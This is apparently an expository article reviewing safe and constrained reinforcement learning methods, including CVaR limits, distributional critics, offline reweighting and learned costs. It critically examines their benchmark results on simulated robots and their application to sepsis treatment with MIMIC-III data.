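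Suppose that 90 of 100 patients have no unsafe hours, five have 8 hours and five have 20. The budget is 10 hours, and α is 5%. At z = 5, ten patients are above the threshold, so z rises. It stops once it passes 8, because only five patients are then above it. At z = 10, the left side is 10 + 0.5/0.05 = 20, the average for those five patients. This is over budget, so λ rises. The cost part of the policy update uses only these five trajectories, and the other 95 affect only the reward part.

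Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, which no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better. They assume a finite number of states and treatments, trajectories of limited length, a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters, and at least one policy strictly within the limit. The step sizes must shrink at different rates, so that z adjusts fastest and λ slowest. Like CPO, the algorithm needs fresh trajectories at every update, so in medicine the limit would hold only for simulated patients.

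The best policy under a CVaR limit may also depend on the cost so far. Chow and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it needs only the step number, the current state and the accumulated cost. Their later algorithms track this cost with the same update rule as Sauté RL, but start from z instead of d. They apply the penalty at the end of the trajectory, in proportion to the overshoot, so a patient who ends 30 hours over the threshold adds 30 times the penalty of one who ends an hour over. In Sauté RL, the penalty depends only on how many steps follow the violation.

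### Why the worst 5% are hard to estimate

In the sepsis comparison of two policies, policy B left 95% of patients with no unsafe hours and 5% with 40 each, so the worst 5% averaged 40 hours. An estimate of this average from 100 simulated patients uses the worst five. In 44% of such batches, fewer than five patients are harmed, so the worst five include patients with no unsafe hours, which lowers the estimate. With three harmed patients, the estimate is 3 × 40/5 = 24 hours.

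The estimate can't exceed 40 hours even when a batch contains more than five harmed patients, so there are no overestimates to cancel the underestimates. Over many batches, the estimate averages about 33 hours, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Larger batches reduce this bias, but basing the estimate on 100 bad trajectories requires simulating 2,000 patients at every update.

Working out which doses to change is even harder. When a trajectory goes badly, the batch algorithm of Chow and colleagues makes all 18 of its treatments less likely, even if only one caused the harm. They warn that the resulting updates can vary widely from batch to batch, especially with long trajectories. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) similarly objects that direct CVaR methods often need a lot of computation or very many trajectories.

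### Predicting the spread of future costs

A *critic* is a neural network that predicts the total reward or cost still to come. A *distributional critic* predicts the probability distribution of that total, not just its average. The algorithm can then calculate CVaR from the predicted distribution for each state and dose, without waiting for a batch of complete trajectories.

Yang and colleagues used this idea in 2021 in worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). According to *GIN* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars that builds on it, the critic predicts the mean and variance of the future cost and treats its distribution as a normal curve. CVaR is then

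> CVaR ≈ mean + standard deviation × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point with a share α of the curve below it. (*GIN* prints Φ where Φ⁻¹ should be.) At α = 5%, the multiple is 2.06.

The normal distribution fits rare, severe harm poorly. Policy B has a mean of 2 unsafe hours and a standard deviation of 8.7, so the formula gives 2 + 2.06 × 8.7, or about 20 hours, when the true figure is 40. With a budget of 25 hours, the algorithm would accept the policy even if its estimates of the mean and variance were perfect.

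A later version of WCSAC predicts quantiles of the cost distribution, so it can represent a distribution of any shape. But with 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the estimate for the worst 5% depends on only the top two. The critic can learn those only from rare trajectories, so the sampling problem now affects the critic.

Errors in the critic also affect the penalty weight λ. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC adjusts λ using the critic's estimate of risk. If the critic underestimates tail risk early in training, λ stays too low and violations continue. Using the costs of recent trajectories to set λ avoids this, but it brings back the problem of small samples.

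A critic that predicts only future cost can miss violations for another reason. Suppose the patient who has used nine of ten allowed hours would use five more on average in the worst 5% of possible futures. The dose passes because five is within the limit of ten, even though the total in those futures would average 14. The designers still need to include the remaining budget in the state and compare future cost with that budget.

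In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested several of these ideas on a simulated robot that must reach a goal among many hazards, including the remaining budget as a state variable, a multiplier driven by recent bad trajectories, and a critic with 32 quantiles. The budget was 25 unsafe events, and they measured the average number of unsafe events in the worst 10% of trajectories. None of the methods brought this average within budget. As the penalties grew stronger, the reward fell towards zero while the average stayed above about 130.

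Each result came from a single training run, and each tail average from ten of 100 trajectories. The multiplier was based on only the ten latest training trajectories, so the "worst 10%" was a single trajectory. But noise is unlikely to explain results more than five times over budget.

On simulated walking and running robots, tail limits were much easier to meet. Several methods succeeded, including ordinary Lagrangian methods with a stricter limit on the average. WCSAC met the limit on two of four such tasks. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce trajectories that are both safe and successful. They found this pattern by comparing tasks and have not shown that it is causal. If the pattern holds in medicine, a better algorithm won't control the tail when every effective treatment harms some patients unpredictably.

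*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports that its method performed similarly to WCSAC in a robot simulator. The comparison provides little evidence about rare harm because it used WCSAC with α = 0.9, which averages over the worst 90% of trajectories and is therefore close to the average over all of them.

### Reweighting recorded trajectories

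Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, avoid the need for new trajectories by starting from recorded ones. Their method, TREBI, treats the records as a probability distribution over whole trajectories and changes the probabilities. For a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) and total cost C(τ),

> new probability ∝ recorded probability × exp( w × R(τ) ) if C(τ) ≤ d, and 0 otherwise

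The weight w determines how strongly the method favours high reward. The new distribution must also stay close to the records, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε. Lin and colleagues prove that a solution exists if the share of recorded trajectories within budget is at least e^(−ε), which is about 37% when ε = 1.

TREBI plans with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic trajectory through many small refinements. Each refinement also pushes the trajectory towards higher reward and, if its predicted cost is over budget, towards lower cost. TREBI then carries out the trajectory's first action, observes the cost, updates the remaining budget by the same rule as Sauté RL, and plans again. The budget can be changed without retraining. Planning is slow, but that would matter little with four hours between doses.

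Lin and colleagues describe the constraint as holding with probability one in theory, but this applies to the planned trajectories. A recorded trajectory combines the doctor's choices with the patient's response, and a policy can control only the choices. Suppose everyone in the records got the same dose, and half had 2 unsafe hours and half had 20. With a budget of 10 hours, TREBI's formula removes the trajectories with 20 and leaves a plan in which nobody exceeds the budget. The plan still gives the same dose, so half of new patients will have 20 unsafe hours.

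Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is exact only when outcomes are deterministic. Their bound on the error in predicted reward has an extra term for random outcomes, which they control by keeping ε small. For sepsis trajectories of 18 steps, that term alone exceeds the largest possible error unless ε is below about 0.12. An ε of that size would require 89% of the recorded trajectories to be within budget already.

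The bound on cost depends on how often each combination of state and treatment occurs in the data. The possible excess over the budget is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving the excess takes four times as many records. With dozens of continuous measurements per patient, exact combinations hardly ever repeat.

The method's largest test was in online advertising, where it bid for slots on a live platform for ten days. It violated the advertisers' limits in 14.69% of trajectories, compared with 18.66% to 22.94% for four other methods. Lin and colleagues attribute the violations to the platform's scale and the widely varying budgets. They did not test the method on medical treatment.

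### Aiming for no unsafe steps at all

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) addresses hard constraints, under which no unsafe step is acceptable, so it sets the budget for the average cost to zero. The ordinary Lagrangian method breaks with a zero budget, because the cost can never be under budget and so λ can never fall.

With a zero budget, CPO, the trust-region method described earlier, may never stop taking recovery steps, which ignore reward. Suppose a blood-pressure drug is safe and effective only if the second dose is smaller than the first, and an untrained policy often fails to reduce the dose. Starting the drug then raises the cost, so every update makes starting it less likely, and CPO may never learn that the drug is safe with a smaller second dose. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO gets stuck this way in an example with two decisions.

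Their method, safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), asks each update for only a fraction β of the possible improvement:

> required reduction = β × ( current cost − lowest cost within the trust region )

In most of the experiments, β is 0.75. The algorithm calculates the best step for safety and the best step for reward, then mixes them. Suppose the safety step would remove 2 unsafe hours and lose 0.3 units of reward, while the reward step would add 1 unsafe hour and gain 3 units. With β = 0.75, the update has to remove at least 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 unsafe hours. A mixture of five-sixths safety step and one-sixth reward step removes 1.5 hours and gains 0.25 units of reward. At β = 1, the algorithm would take the whole safety step, as CPO does.

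Wagner and colleagues prove that, for β below 1, the cost falls to the lowest achievable level and the reward rises to the best possible at that cost. The proof assumes a finite number of states and treatments and an exact solution at every update. For neural networks, they prove only that a small enough step reduces cost, and that it doesn't reduce reward if the safety step doesn't conflict with improving reward. This assumes exact gradients, which a limited batch of trajectories can't provide. None of the methods they tested was close to perfectly safe on the harder robot tasks, and they recommend extra safeguards when the policy is in use.

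SB-TRPO can't accept a positive budget, which limits its use in medicine. If some unsafe steps are unavoidable, it first minimises them, then maximises reward only among the policies with the fewest unsafe steps. An insulin policy trained this way to minimise low glucose could give almost no insulin. The method therefore suits only events that a policy can always prevent, such as a forbidden drug combination.

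### When reviewers can only approve or reject

All of these methods need a cost for each step. Doctors may be unable to supply one, even if they can look at a complete treatment record and tell whether it was acceptable. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, learn the limit from such labels. Their method, TraCeS, trains a neural network to predict the probability that a trajectory is still safe after each step. The credit for a step is the factor by which that probability changes:

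> creditₜ = P(safe up to step t) / P(safe up to step t − 1)

If the first three credits are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, the probability of no violation so far is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75. The third step lowers this probability most, so it gets most of the blame. Training compares only the product of the credits with the label for the whole trajectory, so the reviewer never labels single steps.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The cost of each step becomes −log(credit), which is about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.22 here, or 0.28 in total. Low and Kumar want at least 90% of trajectories to be safe, so the budget is −log(0.9), or 0.105. PPO-Lagrangian can then train the policy as usual, with the network's summary of the history added to the state.

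Without discounting, an average total cost below 0.105 guarantees an average predicted probability of safety of at least 90%. Low and Kumar discount the costs, so this guarantee does not follow. It also depends on the predictions being accurate, which they justify only for an unlimited number of labelled trajectories.

TraCeS also assumes that credits never exceed 1, so a trajectory can't become safer as it continues. This is true of a cumulative dose but not always of a doctor's judgement. A doctor might reject a record that stops while blood pressure is low but approve the full record, in which the next dose corrects it.

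Low and Kumar also tried learning the step costs and the budget directly. The labels don't determine these, because adding the same amount to the budget and to every trajectory's total cost leaves all the labels unchanged. This version failed on several tasks. On a simulated hopping robot with a true budget of 25, its average cost was 284, while that of TraCeS was 17.

TraCeS was tested on 12 tasks, none of them clinical, in which simulated robots had to run, walk or circle within limits. A script labelled each trajectory by comparing its true cost with the budget of 25. Low and Kumar report that TraCeS was safe on all 12 tasks, with rewards close to those of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs. But TraCeS sometimes fell further behind, earning 21% less reward on a simulated running robot, for example.

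In the paper, "safe" means an average cost below 25, although the labels and the 90% target apply to individual trajectories. Many trajectories may have exceeded the limit on one walking task, where the average was 24.1, but the paper doesn't report what share did.

RLSF, a 2024 method by Chirra and colleagues, also learns step costs from labels on trajectories, but Low and Kumar note that the designers must already know the number of constraints and the budget for each. The Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) learns to turn a limit written in ordinary language into costs for individual steps. Researchers have also inferred limits from clinicians' treatment choices, which requires no reviewers.

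The number of labels needed would be a serious obstacle for a hospital. On the eight tasks with detailed results, TraCeS used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled trajectories during training, in addition to those used beforehand to prepare the safety model. At five minutes per record, a doctor would need 333 hours to review 4,000 records. Doctors' labels may also be less consistent than a script's, because two doctors may disagree about the same patient.

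Rare violations would make the labels less informative. Low and Kumar trained their safety model to about 95% accuracy before using it. If reviewers reject only 5% of treatment records, a model that classifies every record as acceptable is also 95% accurate.

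## Comparisons on standard non-medical simulators

Researchers rank most of these algorithms by training them on the same simulated robots, usually on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. According to Wagner and colleagues, OpenAI introduced the original version in 2019, and Ji and colleagues have since maintained and extended it. The simulator reports the exact cost of every step, so researchers can check directly whether a policy met its budget.

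### A robot among hazards

In the Point Goal task, a small robot has to reach a goal on a flat surface. It can turn and drive forwards or backwards, and it senses nearby objects by lidar, which measures distances with light. Its state consists of 60 numbers. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and more for reaching it, so a robot that moves away can end with a negative total.

Hazards are scattered across the surface. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot touches a hazard and 0 if it only comes close. The usual limit is an average total cost of 25 per trajectory. A trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot may touch hazards in about 2.5% of steps on average.

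Other tasks set a speed limit for robots that run, hop or swim. The policy controls speed fairly directly, as it would a cumulative drug dose. It has less direct control over whether the robot avoids hazards, just as it would over whether a patient avoids low blood pressure.

OmniSafe is a code library with ready-made versions of many algorithms, so researchers don't have to implement every method they compare against. According to its documentation page, *Lagrangian Methods*, it includes Lagrangian versions of up to six algorithms. Ji and colleagues also developed a separate library, SafePO.

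DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) is a collection of trajectories recorded in simulators of this kind, for use in offline learning. An algorithm learns from the records alone, and researchers then run the finished policy in the simulator to measure its true reward and cost. A hospital that learns a policy from its own records can't run it to measure these without treating patients.

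### Measures that disagree

Four measures are common:

- *mean return*, the average total reward of a trajectory
- *mean cost*, the average total cost, which researchers compare with the budget
- the share of trajectories over budget
- cost during training, such as how often the policy exceeds its budget and how long it takes to return

Papers, including recent ones, usually report mean return and mean cost, which match the CMDP constraint. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their method met the mean-cost budget in all six settings of another benchmark, HASARD, and beat a human baseline on both mean reward and mean cost in several of them.

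The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The table compares two methods that Wagner and colleagues used to train a simulated swimmer under a speed limit with a budget of zero. SB-TRPO is their own method, and CUP is one of the projection methods described earlier. The last row follows from the two rows above it.

| Measure | SB-TRPO | CUP | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 49 | 38 | SB-TRPO |
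| Mean cost | 0.87 | 0.14 | CUP |
| Share of trajectories over budget | 2% | 10% | SB-TRPO |
| Mean cost of the trajectories over budget | about 44 | about 1.4 | CUP |

SB-TRPO kept more trajectories safe, but the few that failed were severely unsafe. This is similar to the earlier sepsis policy, which kept 95% of patients safe but left each of the others with 40 unsafe hours.

The difference in mean cost may not be reliable. Wagner and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.24 for the mean cost of 0.87 and describe it as variation between five training runs. Five non-negative averages with a mean of 0.87 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.9, so the reported figure must also include variation within runs. It doesn't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

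A method can have a lower mean cost than another but a higher tail cost. *Saute RL* reports the same mean return for two Lagrangian methods, one with the PID multiplier and one with the standard multiplier, on a task in which a simulated car must reach a goal. The PID version had the lower mean cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1% of trajectories had costs of 83 or more, compared with 64 or more for the standard version. A hospital concerned about its worst-off patients would prefer the standard version despite its higher mean cost.

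Wagner and colleagues add a combined measure, *safe reward*, which is the mean return after replacing the return of every unsafe trajectory with zero. Reaching the goal through hazards therefore adds nothing to the score. However, when an unsafe trajectory has a negative return, replacing it with zero raises the score. On Point Goal, for example, CPO had a mean return of −1.5 and a safe reward of −1.3.

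### The same algorithms at two budgets

Two recent studies tested many of the same algorithms under different conditions. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks. They chose the hardest level of the navigation tasks, set the budget to zero, and trained each policy for 20 million steps. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO, their correction to the Lagrangian method, with eleven others on nine tasks. They set the budget to 25 and trained each policy for 10 million steps. Both studies trained every method five times, each time with a different random seed.

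Eight methods appear in both studies. The table gives the Point Goal results for five of them and for SB-TRPO and CSPO. CPPO-PID is PPO with the PID multiplier, and C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that builds the cost limit into the trust region.

| Method | Return, budget 0 (Wagner) | Cost, budget 0 (Wagner) | Return, budget 25 (Belouadah) | Cost, budget 25 (Belouadah) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
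| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 15.6 | 30.8 |
| CPPO-PID | −2.3 | 17 | 6.4 | 25.1 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 19.3 | 24.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | not tested | not tested |
| CSPO | not tested | not tested | 23.8 | 23.7 |

Among these five shared methods, FOCOPS has the highest return in Wagner's results and the second lowest in Belouadah's. With a cost limit of zero, CPO has one of the lowest costs but almost no useful return. With a limit of 25, it has the highest return of the five but exceeds the limit.

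The results of an older benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), are consistent with those at a budget of 25. It found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, while CPO and related methods sacrificed safety to keep reward high, especially on complex robots. So a statement such as "CPO is cautious" is true only for a particular budget and task.

### How much of the lead comes from the set-up

Wagner and colleagues conclude that SB-TRPO is consistently best on either safe reward or the share of safe trajectories. However, they count a method's safe reward only if at least half its trajectories are safe, and its share of safe trajectories only if its safe reward is positive. On Point Goal, FOCOPS had a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO, 2.2 against 1.6, but was left out of the safe reward comparison because only 34% of its trajectories were safe.

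These cut-offs are reasonable, since few people would accept a robot that hits something on two trips out of three. The zero budget matters more, because SB-TRPO is designed for it and most of the others are not. Wagner and colleagues therefore retrained four competitors with a budget of 15. On Point Goal, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2, and 66% of its trajectories had no unsafe step. SB-TRPO's figures were 1.6 and 68%, so most of its lead over C-TRPO on this task had come from the choice of budget.

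They also write that on easier tasks the larger budget made policies less safe without much improvement in reward. Their results support this for two of the four methods on Car Circle, in which a car must drive in circles without leaving a marked area. For the other two, safe reward rose sharply, from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO, although the share of safe trajectories fell to 54% and 69%.

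The swimming task shows the risk of positive budgets more clearly. With a budget of zero, 99% of CPO's trajectories had no unsafe step, but with a budget of 15, almost all had at least one. An optimiser will use its whole budget if that earns even slightly more reward, so a medical budget shouldn't be larger than the amount doctors would accept being used in full.

C-TRPO's policies were the safest on Point Goal, but even with a budget of zero they touched a hazard in 12% of trajectories and moved away from the goal.

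Belouadah and colleagues treat any average cost above 25 as a failure, so some rankings depend on small differences. On Car Goal, PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 27.7 and a cost of 26.8, while CSPO had a reward of 27.1 and a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian's cost has a confidence interval of about ±2, so five runs are too few to tell whether its true average was over the limit.

They also report an *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the results, which keeps one unusual run from dominating the return. When applied to cost, however, it discards the highest quarter of the measurements, which matter most in a safety study.

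CSPO had the best return within the limit on all four navigation tasks. Belouadah and colleagues describe it as consistently best on the speed-limit tasks too, but on HalfCheetah, a running robot, it earned about 2,008, while FOCOPS earned about 2,871 and also stayed within the limit. At least three other methods beat CSPO on this task without exceeding the limit.

Their figures on cost during training are also mixed. After a violation, CSPO returned to the budget fastest on six of the nine tasks. On Point Goal, it took an average of 3.1 epochs (rounds of 20,000 steps) and had 66 violations, while PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1 epochs and had 112. On Point Button, where the robot must press the right button, CSPO again recovered faster but had more violations, 104 compared with 83.

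### Tuning and baselines

Both studies introduced a new setting for their own method. Wagner and colleagues tried values between 0.6 and 0.9 for β, SB-TRPO's safety fraction, and used 0.75 everywhere. They ran the competitors with SafePO's default settings, changing only the budget. Belouadah and colleagues set α, the strength of CSPO's correction, to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for speed limits, while each competitor kept the same settings across all nine tasks.

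Choosing one value for all tasks is fairer, but results also depend on which version of a method is tested. Wagner and colleagues used a version of SB-TRPO that estimates advantages directly from complete trajectories. When they used a critic instead, with β still at 0.75, safe reward on the swimming task fell from 48 to 0.67. On Point Goal, safe reward rose from 1.6 to 5.0, while the share of safe trajectories fell from 68% to 51%.

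Competing methods with the same name can also have different settings in different papers. FOCOPS started with a multiplier of 0.001 in Wagner's experiments and 1 in Belouadah's. PPO-Lagrangian learned from batches of 64 steps in one study and 512 in the other. The penalty weight in P3O was 10 in one study and 20 in the other. These differences may explain part of the gap between the two studies, as may the budgets and Belouadah's tasks, which were probably easier.

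Reported results for the PID multiplier vary widely. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues reported that it set a new state of the art in Safety Gym. Two years later, *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, even after considerable tuning. In Belouadah's results on Point Goal, CPPO-PID's return was less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's. A competing method's poor score is therefore weak evidence against it unless someone has tuned it as carefully as the new method.

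### Sensitivity to the multiplier

Lagrangian methods are a common baseline, so their sensitivity to the multiplier λ affects many comparisons. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) focuses on these methods, citing robotics, navigation and power systems as motivating uses.

Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting value of λ and how fast it changes. With PPO-Lagrangian, high starting values often led to policies that left much of the budget unused, while low ones could lead to long violations or oscillating costs. CSPO reached similar final results from starting values between 0.001 and 0.05, but at 0.1 it too became overcautious.

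Hazra and colleagues likewise call Lagrangian methods very sensitive to their settings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute violations under both the standard and PID rules to this sensitivity and to the delay in the multiplier. They report 74% fewer violations with their own controller in the most favourable comparison. All three groups were promoting an alternative, but their agreement on the problem is still informative because Stooke and colleagues had already explained why the delay occurs.

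Repeated training can also produce very different policies from the same settings. In Wagner's results on a hopping robot, an average of 58% of PPO-Lagrangian's trajectories were safe, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. A spread that large means most measurements were close to 0% or 100%. A hospital would use one trained policy, not the average of five, so it would need to test that policy.

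### What robots can show about treatment

These experiments test the optimiser under favourable conditions, because the cost is known exactly and the algorithm can collect as much experience as it needs. Twenty million steps would fill about 1.1 million sepsis stays of 18 decisions each, whereas the sepsis simulator described earlier came from the records of about 17,000 people. If a policy exceeds its budget here, researchers can rule out missing records and look for a fault in the update, the settings or the task.

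Good results on Point Goal provide no evidence that a method can handle the added difficulties of hospital data. A blood test has a result only if someone ordered it, whereas the robot's sensors report at every step. Two patients with identical readings can respond differently to the same insulin dose, while every trajectory of a task uses the same robot. Insulin may cause low glucose hours later, but touching a hazard has an immediate cost. A medical cost also has to reflect a judgement about whether one harm is worse than another, which Point Goal doesn't require because every contact has a cost of 1.

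The tests are still worth running. If a method exceeds its cost limit when the cost is exact and it has millions of trials, there is little reason to expect it to stay within the limit when both the cost and the patient's response are estimates. The tests are also cheap and harm no one, and other researchers can repeat them.

The case against a method is strongest when it fails under the conditions it was built for. CPO's low return with a budget of zero is weak evidence of how it would handle a positive limit on hours of low blood pressure. Similarly, a method that struggles over 1,000 steps of continuous steering may still work on 18 decisions with 25 possible treatments. FOCOPS's average cost of 30.8 is more worrying because it exceeds the usual budget of 25, which is the kind of limit FOCOPS was designed to meet. Its success on HalfCheetah suggests that the fault depends on the task,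 so a developer would need to test it on simulated patients before adopting or rejecting it.

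## Studies on hospital records

Hospital records come from real patients, but researchers have to estimate the benefits and harms of a new policy from patients who were never treated under it.

Many studies on hospital records use MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 intensive-care admissions. Yan and colleagues used it to test offline guarded safe reinforcement learning (OGSRL), which limits both unsafe steps and treatment unlike any in the records.

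### A budget for unfamiliar treatment

OGSRL starts with a model of how sepsis patients respond to fluids and vasopressors. Given a patient's state and a pair of doses, the model finds the most similar cases in the records and predicts the next state from what happened in those cases. Repeating this step produces a simulated trajectory.

A model of this kind makes a prediction even when no recorded case is similar. If a policy proposes 50 litres of fluid in four hours, the closest cases might be patients who received 5 litres, and the model would predict that this patient will do as well as they did. A policy trained on the model can therefore drift towards absurd doses without the model predicting any harm.

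To prevent this, OGSRL adds a guard that estimates how densely the records cover each combination of state and doses, and classifies the sparsest combinations as out of distribution. The designers choose the cut-off. At 5%, the guard rejects the least typical 5% of the treatment that doctors gave, and anything less typical.

CPO, the trust-region method described earlier, then looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays within a budget for each of these:

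- combinations of state and doses that the guard rejects
- oxygen saturation below 92%
- urine output below 0.5 mL per kg per hour, or 160 mL per four-hour step for a patient who weighs 80 kg

As explained earlier, the first budget also limits the probability that a trajectory contains any rejected combination.

The reward at each step is 1 divided by SOFA, an organ-function score where higher numbers are worse. This gives very little weight to improvements in the sickest patients. An improvement from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while an improvement from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.008.

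The choice of state variables is also surprising, because it leaves out blood pressure, which vasopressors are given to raise. Yan and colleagues kept ten changing measurements that correlate with SOFA, including oxygen levels, urine output and total fluid so far, and added age, sex and readmission status. Two patients who differ only in blood pressure would therefore get the same dose.

### What the proofs require

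Yan and colleagues prove that with enough records, the guard is unlikely to accept unfamiliar combinations. But their formula requires implausibly few records. With a margin of 0.01 for sampling error in the guard's threshold, 13 recorded combinations would be enough for 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result for this kind of error, would require about 15,000, because it squares the margin instead of the number of records. The proof applies to a guard built from polynomials, which was too slow for a large dataset, so the experiments used a density estimate instead.

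A second result puts an upper limit on the error in a policy's predicted reward and cost. The limit depends on a bandwidth, roughly the distance within which two cases count as similar. A smaller bandwidth makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer cases to compare. The formula has 28 dimensions, with 13 state variables now, 13 at the next step and two doses. Halving the bandwidth without increasing the sampling error would therefore take 2²⁸ (about 268 million) times as many records. The result shows that the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it can't establish that a few hundred thousand treatment decisions are enough to make it small.

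### An estimated mortality of 1.38%

Yan and colleagues trained and evaluated the method on 18,923 stays, using 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records, and with a variant called CCQL. They also trained policies on the patient model with TRPO, a trust-region method without cost budgets. They measured agreement as the share of steps at which the policy's doses were close to the doctor's.

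| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | not applicable | 6.32% |
| CQL | 79% | 4.86% |
| CQL with guard | 91% | 5.53% |
| CCQL | 83% | 4.81% |
| CCQL with guard | 83% | 5.17% |
| TRPO on the patient model | 0.004% | no estimate |
| TRPO with guard | 57% | 2.32% |
| CPO on the patient model | 0.004% | no estimate |
| CPO with guard (OGSRL) | 55% | 1.38% |

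The guard made the biggest difference to the policies trained on the patient model. Without it, they almost never agreed with doctors, and CPO's average change in fluid dose between steps was 49,200 (about 49 litres, if the unit is millilitres). With the guard, the average change was 647, close to the doctors' 648. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the unguarded policies were clearly unusable whatever their estimated mortality.

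For CQL and CCQL, however, the guard raised the estimated mortality. Yan and colleagues write that guarded policies reduced mortality further, but this is true only of the other methods. CQL's estimate may have risen because the guard pulled its choices closer to those of the doctors, whose estimated mortality was higher. This would not explain the rise for CCQL, whose agreement with the doctors did not change. Both increases are fairly small compared with the variation between the five training runs.

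OGSRL had about half as many steps with low oxygen as the doctors, and 19.6% fewer with low urine output. TRPO with the guard reduced steps with low urine output by 19.0% without a budget for urine output, so the urine budget seems to have added little. These reductions are relative to usual care, so a policy could achieve them and still exceed a budget.

Yan and colleagues estimated mortality by letting the policy treat simulated patients, each starting from the recorded state of a test patient, so no real patient received the policy's doses. Each simulation covered up to about three days of treatment, and they counted a death if it reached a "dead" state in that time.

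The test used the same kind of patient model as the training. If the training model wrongly predicts that patients recover after a certain dose, the policy learns to give that dose, and a similar model will probably make the same mistake in the test. The short simulation also counts anyone who would die on day five as a survivor. In the sepsis simulator described earlier, which also comes from MIMIC-III, 12% of patients die even under the best possible policy. Different definitions of death may explain some of the gap between 12% and 1.38%, but they make the lower figure a poor guide to how many sepsis patients would survive.

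### Learning the cost from doctors' choices

OGSRL needs designers to decide what counts as unsafe. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, try to learn this from how doctors treat patients. They first wrote a cost function by hand, which added 1 for more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and 1 for a vasopressor dose above 1 µg per kg per minute. The resulting policy gave almost no vasopressor, with a maximum dose of 0.0011.

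Their alternative has four steps:

1. Train a model on the records to imitate doctors' treatment and to predict each patient's next state and reward.
2. Ask the model for trajectories with a higher total reward than doctors achieve, and label these as violations.
3. Train a second network to assign low costs to the doctors' trajectories and high costs to the generated ones.
4. Train a policy with any constrained algorithm, using the learned cost.

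The second network takes both the treatment history and the current state as input. Fang and colleagues found that doctors gave different vasopressor doses to patients with the same current measurements, which suggests that the doctors took earlier events into account.

In the sepsis records, patients with higher learned costs died more often. The cost also rose with SOFA score and lactate, and when blood pressure or heart rate left the normal range. Fang and colleagues conclude that the cost reflects the quality of treatment. But very ill patients have abnormal measurements and high mortality even when their treatment is excellent, so the cost may mostly measure how ill they are.

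The policy trained with this cost never gave a vasopressor dose above 0.11. Doctors gave doses above 0.75 in 2.27% of steps, and an earlier reinforcement learning policy did so in 7.44%. Fang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range and describe their policy as not overly conservative, but a policy that never exceeds 0.11 would undertreat any patient who needs 0.2.

Fang and colleagues also report a root mean square error of 1.13 between the policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors', compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. This conflicts with the maximum dose of 0.11. Doses that small can add at most 0.11 to the error of the zero-dose policy, bringing it to no more than 0.43, so the two results can't describe the same policy in the same units.

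### A score that can reward undertreatment

To test whether their policy's doses were linked to survival, Fang and colleagues selected equal numbers of patients who lived and died. They ranked these patients by how close the doctor's dose was to the policy's and calculated the percentage of the closer half who survived. A policy unrelated to survival would score about 50%. Theirs scored 60.0% for the two drugs together, and the same algorithm without a cost scored 58.9%, so the learned cost added about one percentage point. With one of the four algorithms tested, a cost written by a language model scored higher than the learned one.

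This score can favour a policy that does nothing. Suppose that among 100 survivors and 100 patients who died, 80 survivors and 50 of those who died received no vasopressor, because they were less ill. A policy that never gives the drug matches these 130 patients. If 100 of them are picked at random as the half whose treatment was closest to the policy, about 62% will be survivors. For vasopressors alone, the policy with the learned cost scored 65%, and its low doses may account for much of that.

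Fang and colleagues assume that the recorded treatment was optimal in both safety and benefit, but acknowledge that this may be false. If it is, the network also learns doctors' mistakes. For example, if doctors often leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated, the network learns to assign a low cost to doing so.

The second training step creates the opposite problem. It treats any trajectory with a better result than the doctors' as having broken a rule, so the network may assign a high cost to a real improvement in care. Asking clinicians to review a sample of high-cost and low-cost trajectories would help find both kinds of error.

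### Penalties for four dangerous decisions

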